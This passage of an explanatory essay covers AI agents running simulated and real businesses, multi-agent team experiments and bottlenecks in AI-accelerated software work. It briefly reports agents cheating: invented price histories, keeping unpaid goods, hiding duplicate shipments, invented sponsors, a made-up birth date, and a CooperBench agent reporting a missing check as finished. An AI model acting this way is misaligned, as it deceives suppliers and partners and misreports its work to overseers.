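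Agents rarely recovered from such episodes. Petersson found no clear link between the failures and when the context window filled up, so a shortage of memory doesn't explain them. One plausible explanation is that an agent's earlier messages are part of its prompt, so once they contain a false belief, each new message is likely to build on it. If so, two runs of the same model could differ only in whether it misread one delivery date early on.

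Vending-Bench 2, the current version, lasts a simulated year and starts with $500. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. These are some of the scores that Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) report, averaged over five or six runs:

| Developer | Model | Balance after one year |
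|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | $7,524 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |

A better model can evidently earn much more with the same tools. GPT-6 Astra made about twice as much as GPT-5.5. But newer models don't always earn more, as Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. Andon Labs found that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at getting low prices. These models' profits now depend more on commercial skill than on avoiding a collapse.

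The human baseline is much weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, about four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. But this is a calculation of what good play could earn, not a person's actual score. In the original version, the average run of a now long-outdated model beat the human participant.

Some of the models' profit also comes from cheating. Opus 5.5 invented price histories when negotiating, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Outside a simulation, a supplier treated this way could stop delivering or sue.

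### How errors build up

Long jobs are hard even for a reliable agent. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the job, then

chance of finishing n steps = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without a mistake. According to a slide from the AI Engineer conference (2026), Vending-Bench 2 takes about 2,000 turns, while the other tests listed take 175 or fewer. The same agent would almost never complete 2,000 steps without a mistake.

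Catching mistakes changes the result completely. If the agent detects and repairs a share d of its errors before they do harm, then

chance of finishing n steps = (1 − (1 − p) × (1 − d))ⁿ

| Errors repaired | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | About 1 in 540 million |
| Half | 61% | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 90% | 90% | 14% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% |

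Over 100 steps, repairing 90 percent of errors is as good as making a tenth as many. But checking can also introduce errors. Suppose an agent gets 1 percent of steps wrong, and a checker catches 90 percent of those errors but spoils 1 percent of the steps that were right. The error rate per step is then 0.1 percent from missed errors plus 0.99 percent from spoiled steps, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without an error is 33 percent, slightly worse than the 37 percent with no checking.

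Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Ord, who found that AI systems' results on METR's mostly software tasks fit this kind of steady decay. If the error rate is constant, the jobs an agent can finish 80 percent of the time are about a third as long as those it can finish half the time. The jobs it can finish 99 percent of the time are only about one-seventieth as long as those it can finish half the time.

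Running a shop is more forgiving than the formula, because most mistakes only cost money. An agent that underprices a cube can still sell drinks the next day. Whether it recovers from serious confusion matters more. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance each day of becoming badly confused. If it never recovers, it has only a 2.6 percent chance of still working normally after a year. If it has an even chance of recovering each day, it works normally on about 98 percent of days. The early models in Vending-Bench were close to the first case. In Anthropic's shop, compulsory checks helped stop mistakes before they reached a customer.

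### A boutique, a café and 15 websites

Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, opened in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna chose the stock, hired contractors and interviewed staff by phone. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Luna also failed to schedule any staff, which closed the shop for three days.

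The shop lost about $13,000 in its first month. After four months it was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had calculated that the shop needed to make about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. If that figure means sales, it looks too low, because rent alone is nearly $250 a day, before wages and stock. But new shops often lose money in their first months, and there is no similar shop with a human manager to compare this one with.

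Luna was a lenient boss. It approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop, and responded to 27 late arrivals with reassurance. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). It recommended dismissing the employee only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess the employee again. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

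A Stockholm café run by a Gemini-based agent called Mona took in about $4,800 in its first two weeks. Mona got permits and hired two baristas, but it ordered 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that weren't on the menu, according to Dukach's Russian-language opinion piece *Как ИИ управляет реальным бизнесом*.

Other problems can appear when agents work unsupervised for months. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that Andon Labs gave each of four models a radio station and $20 to start with. Claude Haiku 4.5 spent the rest of its money on protest songs and tried to quit. Grok repeated a weather message every three minutes for 84 days and invented sponsors, while GPT stayed competent throughout.

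The newest test used the strongest models. On 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses of their own devising, with $1,000 per business. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that all 15 lost money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the revenue and the rules, which banned cold outreach and required delivery within 24 hours:

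| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

These losses exclude the cost of running the models. Astra ranked first because it spent the least, so the ranking is weak evidence of which agent would manage a business best. Fable sold mostly funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders. It turned 1.7 percent of clicks on its adverts into sales, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. Fable's businesses lost $1,013 in total on revenue of $698, so they must have spent about $1,711. At a 4 percent rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, nearly enough to break even if the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. But a three-day-old company with no reviews would probably sell less than a typical one, whether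 a person or an AI ran it.

### Would a person in the same position do better?

The failures in these businesses have different causes, and a human manager of similar overall ability would share some of them:

| What was lacking | Examples | Would a person in the same position fail too? |
|---|---|---|
| Good judgement | Selling cubes below cost, bringing back discounts, approving leave that closed the shop | Usually not |
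| Memory or information | Forgetting the attendance policy, not knowing about the onion law | Often |
| Tools | Being unable to see what stock had cost, inspect a shelf or make a phone call | Yes |
| Legal or social standing | Being unable to sign a lease, employ staff or verify an advertising account | Yes, if the person had no legal identity |

Most people would learn from being told that nearly all their customers get a staff discount. A kind, inexperienced manager might be as lenient as Luna, but probably not for 17 late shifts. Claudius's belief that it could wear a blazer and the worst collapses in Vending-Bench are flaws specific to machines.

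Memory is harder to classify. A person who woke each morning with no memories, only a pile of notes, would also lose track of policies. But Luna's policy was in its records, and it found the policy as soon as someone told it to look. Part of the failure was not realising that a rule might apply, which is closer to poor judgement. Most human shopkeepers would have missed the onion law too.

A remote human manager who couldn't visit the shop would have to rely on other people for deliveries and stock checks, as Claudius did. In the 15 online businesses, the agents' phone number could receive calls but not make them, according to GSMinfo's *ШІ-моделі від OpenAI, Anthropic і Google запустили 15 бізнесів*, a Ukrainian news report. Owners can remove this kind of handicap without improving the model, as Anthropic did by showing Claudius what its stock had cost.

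Owners can lend an agent legal standing too. Andon Labs signed Luna's lease and legally employs its staff. The online businesses had bank accounts and debit cards, but no way to prove who was running them. Microsoft blocked Fable's advertising account for lack of verification documents, so every sale came through Google. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked people for help 21 times. Some sign-up forms required a date of birth. Fable refused to enter a false one, while Neon twice made one up. A human manager with no more business sense than either model could have entered their real date of birth.

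## Do copies of one AI work well together?

In Anthropic's shop, the AI chief executive ran on the same model as the manager and made much the same mistakes. Writers on AI risk had expected using copies to be an advantage. Bostrom's "copy clan" would have a common goal, and Sotala suggested that identical minds could cooperate perfectly, with no losses to selfish members and no need to police them. Sotala also expected copies to misunderstand each other less, because they should attach the same ideas to the same words, which people don't always do.

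In experiments on teams of language-model agents, the best team on one test did 81 percent better than a single agent, and the worst team on another did 70 percent worse.

### Why groups of people underperform

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why large groups often fail to get things that all their members want. This happens with public goods, which benefit everyone in the group, including those who didn't help pay for them.

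Suppose 100 shopkeepers want street lighting. Every $10 contributed brings in $50 of extra profit, split evenly among all the shops. The contributor gets back 50 cents and loses $9.50, so a selfish shopkeeper free-rides, letting the others pay. If they all free-ride, the street gets no lighting, even though each would be $40 better off if they all contributed $10 and received $50 back.

In general, a selfish member contributes only if

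b ÷ n > c

where b is the benefit to the whole group, n is the number of members and c is the cost of contributing. On a street with four shops, each contributor gets back $12.50 for $10, so the lights go up. Sotala gives the example of a large company that lobbies for its whole industry because its own share of the benefit covers the cost, while smaller companies free-ride.

A member that cares only about the group's total compares b with c and ignores the group's size, n. It gains $40 from every contribution, whether the group has four members or four billion. So a shared goal would solve Olson's problem. Sotala thinks designers could build minds with no self-interest, but doubts that copies of a human mind would automatically cooperate better than people do.

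Even then, a team needs more than a shared goal. Its members also need to know what the others are doing. To catch each other's mistakes, they have to make different ones, so being identical helps least with this.

### Does the same model have the same goal?

In a social dilemma, each player does better by being selfish, but all of them do better if they all cooperate. Language models often act selfishly in these games. *CoopEval* (2026) tested models on four social dilemmas and found that reasoning models, and some models without reasoning, failed to cooperate unless the rules gave them a reason to, such as a reputation to protect. When successful strategies were allowed to spread, cooperative players such as GPT-4o died out and everyone's payoffs fell.

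Models from the same company also differ in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that two of Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated 39 to 40 percent of the time, while four of its larger models did so 69 to 72 percent of the time. If two players each cooperate 70 percent of the time and choose independently, both cooperate in only 49 percent of rounds.

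These games score each player separately, so a model that looks after its own score may just be playing by the rules. The results show that training alone doesn't give copies a common goal, but not that copies would undermine a common project. Many agents will have separate goals because they work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that in a team of such agents, the same act can be loyal to one employer and a failure for another. For example, if a buyer's agent reveals the most that the buyer would pay, the seller's agent can hold out for that price.

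### Two programmers with one goal

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite case, in which two agents share a goal but can't see each other's work. In each of 652 tasks, two agents add different features to the same program. The features are compatible, but the agents usually have to change overlapping code. Each agent sees only its own assignment and edits its own copy of the program, though they can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes and tests both features. If the changes don't fit together, both agents fail, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

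Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that had to add both features. The pairs could use more computation in total, because each agent could take up to 100 actions.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but turning messages off didn't significantly affect their success. Messages helped them avoid editing the same lines. Their changes conflicted 29 percent of the time when an agent stated its plan at the start, compared with 52 percent otherwise. In one case, two agents agreed exactly who would edit which lines, and their changes merged without conflict, but the program didn't work because they had never discussed what values their code should use.

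Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find the causes:

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent ignored what its partner had clearly said | 42% | One agent heard its partner's plan, then worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist |
| An agent broke a promise | 32% | One agent promised a check at lines 100–104 and reported it finished, but it was missing |
| The agents communicated badly | 26% | One asked which approach its partner preferred and got no reply |

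This is evidence against the prediction that copies would understand each other. In the most common failure, the agent had the information but didn't use it. Shared concepts might prevent misunderstandings of words, but those weren't the most common problem. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may be partly to blame, since it teaches models to distrust claims they can't check, and an agent in this experiment couldn't check anything its partner said about its code. They contrast the agents with human teams, but the experiment included no human pairs.

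On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Part of the drop may have come from having more features to get right. If each extra agent adds a feature that has to work, and features succeed independently, a rate of 68.6 percent for two agents implies 57 percent for three and 47 percent for four. The actual rates were lower, so coordination probably did get harder.

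### Newer models and better rules

Later results on the same tasks are less discouraging. They come from Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, who also checked the tasks themselves and judged 183 of the 652 defective. One task told agents to name a setting "compress", for example, while its tests looked for "compression". Removing these tasks raises the scores but leaves the ranking of the three arrangements the same:

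| Model and tasks | One agent | Two equal partners | A lead agent with team members |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all 652 tasks | 55.5% | 50.5% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.5, the 469 sound tasks | 66.3% | 59.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 47 sound tasks | 55% | 28% | – |

With GPT-5.5, equal partners did almost as well as a single agent, and a team with a leader did better than either. Extra computation may explain part of that team's advantage. It is also unclear whether better models explain why equal partners improved on the original experiment, because the GPT-5.5 partners shared their work through git, a system for tracking and merging changes to code. Opus 4.6 is also newer than the models in the original experiment, but its success rate halved when two copies worked as a pair.

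Du and colleagues then tested their own system, Relic, with pairs of Opus 4.6 agents. After something goes wrong, the agents can propose a rule, and software enforces it once they adopt it. One rule blocked changes to shared parts of a program until a reviewer had seen up-to-date test results. Pairs solved 28 of the 47 tasks with Relic and 13 without it, while a single agent solved 26. The two-task lead over a single agent could easily be luck, but the improvement over pairs without Relic is too large to dismiss.

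A larger experiment gave ten software projects to three models. Every arrangement had the same number of scheduling steps, but their use of tokens differed greatly:

| Arrangement | Requirements fully met | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.2% | 3.4 million |
| Eight agents with roles and peer review | 16.0% | 45.2 million |
| A team with software that helps choose each member's next action | 14.1% | 4.3 million |
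| The same team with enforced rules | 19.8% | 7.3 million |

The ordinary eight-agent team met about twice as many requirements as one agent but used 13 times as many tokens. No one tested a single agent with 45 million tokens, so the extra tokens may explain some of the gain. The third arrangement is more impressive because it met 71 percent more requirements than one agent with only 26 percent more tokens, though the software that chose the actions may have contributed as much as the extra agents.

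Much of the ordinary team's work never reached the finished program. In one run, it approved 168 changes but merged only two into the main version. The team with enforced rules approved 118 and merged 76.

### Jobs that divide and jobs that don't

The CooperBench tasks are all programming tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six tests, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, the agents debated as equals, reported to a coordinator, or did both.

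| Task | One agent's score | Best team, relative to one agent | Worst team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents, but the results varied in a clear pattern. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could assess its operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and covered less.

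The Minecraft tasks involve little work that agents can divide. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The recipe took only a moment to look up and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was needed, and the team used up its budget on messages.

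Kim and colleagues capped the total number of rounds, so each member of a team got fewer rounds than a single agent did. But they report that teams still used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance, so the computation wasn't fully equal. The gains in finance may therefore reflect some extra computation, and the losses in Minecraft are more striking because extra computation didn't prevent them.

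They also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once the single agent scores above about 45 percent. This is a useful rough guide, but part of the pattern arises because they measure gains relative to the single agent's score. An agent that scores 35 percent can improve by at most 186 percent, while one that scores 57 percent can improve by only 75 percent. Their full statistical model, which includes this effect, explains little more than a third of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. The two programming tests also used only 20 tasks each.

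Kim and colleagues say that agents working separately amplify errors 17.2 times, and agents with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, but teams failed at tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

An earlier study by Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined over 1,600 runs of seven multi-agent systems and listed 14 ways they fail. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises these failures in three groups: poor design, such as unclear roles; agents working at cross purposes; and inadequate checking of results. The study didn't compare teams with single agents given equal computation, so it can't show which tasks benefit from more agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) observes that AI teams often fail in the same ways as human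 teams, but may do so more frequently.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied team size in web development. It found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose as teams grew beyond that. Total token use kept rising as teams grew. The team size with the lowest token use per agent does not necessarily produce the best website.

### Sixteen agents build a compiler

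The best-known success of a large team came in February 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. Ríos (2026) reports in *Claude built a C compiler* that the work took about two weeks and that no person wrote any of the core code.

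No agent was in charge. Each one chose its next task and claimed it by adding a text file to a shared folder, and Git prevented two agents from claiming the same task. Carlini supplied large sets of tests with known correct results, so agents didn't have to trust each other's claims that something worked.

This went well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass. Then the agents tried to build Linux, which was effectively a single test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random. The new compiler handled the rest, so different agents ran into different bugs.

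Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But the compiler still needed GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran slowly. The project shows that a team of copies can build something large, but it doesn't show that a team was the most efficient way to do it, because nobody gave a single agent the same $20,000. The team also relied on unusually good tests and could compare its results with GCC's, whereas a team writing a company's strategy has no such reference for checking its answer.

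### When three votes are no better than one

Without such a test, a team can check an answer by having several agents work it out separately and taking a vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of three agents is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

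If the three always make the same mistakes, voting leaves them at 80 percent. Real systems lie somewhere in between. In a simple model, all the agents give the same answer on a share r of questions and answer independently on the rest. The share r is also the correlation between any two agents' errors.

| Number of voters | Independent errors (r = 0) | Partly shared errors (r = 0.5) | Identical errors (r = 1) |
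|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.8% | 80% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 89.4% | 80% |
| A very large number | 100% | 90% | 80% |

With a correlation of 0.5, eleven voters do slightly worse than three independent ones, and even a million copies couldn't exceed 90 percent accuracy. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If three independent agents are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 35 percent of the time.

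Copies of one model don't always give the same answer, because language models choose their words partly at random. Voting among copies can therefore remove occasional slips, but not a bias or blind spot that every copy has. Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. For example, the models from three companies that misread the flag would have voted unanimously for the wrong answer.

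Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues measured this more broadly, across more than 350 models, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. The 60 percent figure rules out independence, but it isn't the same quantity as r, so it can't be looked up in the table.

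Discussion doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites evidence that agents in a debate gradually move towards agreement and can talk a correct minority out of its answer. It also cites a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at much lower cost.

An outside test is much more powerful than a vote because only one agent has to be right. If three agents each fail 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. This helps explain why teams of copies have done so well at building a compiler, where running the program usually exposes a wrong answer.

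### Are human groups any different?

Human groups also vary a great deal, and psychologists disagree about why. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles and making moral judgements. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor, which they called collective intelligence, accounted for more than 40 percent of the variation. This factor was only weakly related to the members' own intelligence. Groups did better when their members were good at reading other people's emotions and took turns speaking.

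Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from several of these studies and found little support for a general factor. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran new experiments in which the members' own IQs explained most of the differences between groups. Riedl and colleagues (2021), including Woolley, combined data on more than 1,300 groups and found the factor again. They also found that the way a group worked together mattered more than its members' skill.

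Teams of copies allow an experiment that is impossible with people, because every member has exactly the same ability. The two kinds of Opus 4.6 pair attempted the same tasks, and one kind solved more than twice as many as the other. This shows that organisation can make a large difference to AI teams when individual ability stays fixed, though it can't settle a dispute about people.

### What copies can already do

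One clear advantage of copying is that a new team member can start with everything the others have learned. Du and colleagues tested this by giving a set of working rules to new agents on new projects. Without the rules, the agents passed 25.4 percent of the tests. They passed 34.6 percent with the rules as text, and 41.2 percent when software also enforced them. The gain from enforcement is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.7 to 15.6 points. Still, it suggests that even copies benefit from institutions, and that rules work better when agents don't have to remember to follow them.

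Copies can also work in parallel on a job that divides into separate parts, especially if something outside the team can check each part. Whether they keep each other informed depends on how people set up the team. For the same model, working with a partner can halve the success rate or not lower it at all.

Perfect cooperation between copies is still a prediction. In the team experiments, people supplied the common goal for one job at a time, and the largest team had 16 members. Nobody has seen whether copies would share a goal for months without people supplying it, or whether a billion copies could merge their learning every hour, as Bostrom imagined. If they could, they would solve Olson's problem and most of the problems in CooperBench, but they would also share even more of their mistakes.

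## Software and AI research: what limits output when thinking is cheap

Sixteen copies of Claude could write a compiler in two weeks partly because tests showed them immediately whether each part worked. Most software also needs people to review it, release it and start using it, and AI has sped up those steps much less than it has sped up coding.

### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the difference for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools. Autocomplete tools suggest code as the developer types. Interactive agents edit and run code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task by themselves and return finished changes.

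A simple comparison of adopters with non-adopters would be misleading, because many apparent non-adopters use AI privately. Demirer and colleagues instead matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, who had been about as active that day and over the previous 12 weeks. Before adoption, the two groups' output followed similar trends. These are the gains for developers who adopted all three kinds of tool:

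| What developers produced | Output, as a multiple of what it would have been |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

180 percent more commits led to only 30 percent more releases. The biggest drop is between lines of code and files, but it may not be a real loss, since AI tools may write longer code for the same job. The drop between pull requests and projects matters more. Autonomous agents can do every step up to submitting a pull request, but people still decide what to build, review the changes and launch the software. Demirer and colleagues think most of the gain was lost at these human steps. Counting releases may exaggerate the loss, though, because a release with ten improvements counts the same as a release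 with one.

They then checked four marketplaces for software, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's store but hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in the first three months after launch, judging by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps found almost no users. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data don't show which. People also have limited time to spend on apps. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where finding customers isn't a problem.

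### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025, one company's chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged into the main code within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses internal records to cover 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 to 44.3.

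AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two stricter methods gave only 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero, though these methods tend to understate a gain that grows with use. The company had modern tools and no spending limits, so most others should expect a smaller gain. Even there, the gain was only about 12 percent in older code projects, compared with 44 percent in those started since 2022.

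The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company later reversed 1.4 times as many changes per developer, but the number of changes grew faster, so the share reversed did not rise.

Human reviewers couldn't keep up. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many on average. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent.

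This relieved the bottleneck but may have weakened the checks, since similar models tend to miss the same mistakes. The steady share of reversals is reassuring, but it wouldn't reveal code that works now but will be hard to maintain later.

### Why one fast step helps so little

Amdahl's law applies to speedups from AI as well as from extra processors. If the steps that AI speeds up take a fraction f of a job's original time and become s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s) times faster.

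Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI does 80 hours of that work ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the job takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Those steps become twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

The slow steps now take 20 of the 28 hours. Doubling the AI's speed again would cut the job to 24 hours, while doubling the speed of the people doing the slow steps would cut it to 18. A company that already produces code quickly should therefore probably spend any additional money on review.

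The law treats f as fixed, but companies can change it by handing more steps to AI, as this one did with review. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research in which better technology both lets each chip do more of the work that AI can already do and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The two kinds of task complement each other in this model, so more AI work can raise output only up to a limit unless the share that only people can do keeps shrinking.

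### Can thinking replace computing power?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, as well as people or machines to think of them. Someone short of computing power might be able to think harder and run one well-chosen experiment instead of ten. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula that uses it is

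F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

where

- F is the total research effort
- K is the computing power available for experiments
- L is the amount of thinking, whether people or AI systems do it
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on computing power.

If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits output. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

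In this table, the two inputs have equal weight and computing power never changes:

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

The row for σ = 0.5 is Amdahl's law again, with half the job sped up. Demirer and colleagues estimated σ at 0.25 for software, where the two inputs are the output of one stage and the effort at the next. They also show that when σ is below 1, even unlimited output at one stage has a limited effect on the next. In the notation used here, the limit is γ^(σ/(σ−1)). If σ is 0.25 and the scarce input has a weight of only 10 percent, an infinite supply of the other input would raise output by a factor of 2.2. But they hold people's effort at the later stages fixed, and a developer who saved time writing code could spend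 more time on review.

Forecasts depend heavily on σ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets σ to 1 for technology in general and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour makes up about 70 percent of research spending in American data. With those values, multiplying thinking by 1,000 multiplies research effort by 126, before any allowance for duplicated work. With the same weight and σ at 0.25, research effort is multiplied by only 1.5. Spending shares can help estimate the weight, but a single year's share isn't enough to estimate σ, which depends on how people respond when one input becomes scarce or expensive.

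### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to prices. If a company keeps its costs as low as it can, then

ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + a constant

where H is the number of researchers, w is their wage and r is the price of computing power. If computing power becomes half as expensive relative to wages, a company with σ at 2.58 will use about six times as much of it per researcher. A company with σ at 0 will use no more than before.

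Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, so thinking could easily replace computing power. Then they changed one assumption. The largest AI models have grown enormously, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. In the second version, the input is therefore the number of experiments a company can run at close to full size:

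number of experiments = x × research computing power ÷ computing power used to train the company's models

where x allows for what researchers can learn from smaller experiments. Now the estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

Both versions describe the same history. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But models grew so quickly that the cost of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. On the second view, companies spent more on computing because they had no other way to test their ideas.

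The main disagreement is therefore about whether researchers have to test ideas at full scale. The value of x doesn't affect the estimate as long as it stays constant. An AI system that could predict the results of large experiments from small ones better than people can would raise x, and so get more out of the same chips.

The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. According to the one press report Whitfill and Wu had, OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The headcounts also include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from sources such as job advertisements.

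Some researchers expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI and the better systems then improve it faster, without any new chips. Whitfill and Wu show that this could happen if σ is above 1, as long as good ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, it would require each improvement to make the next one easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

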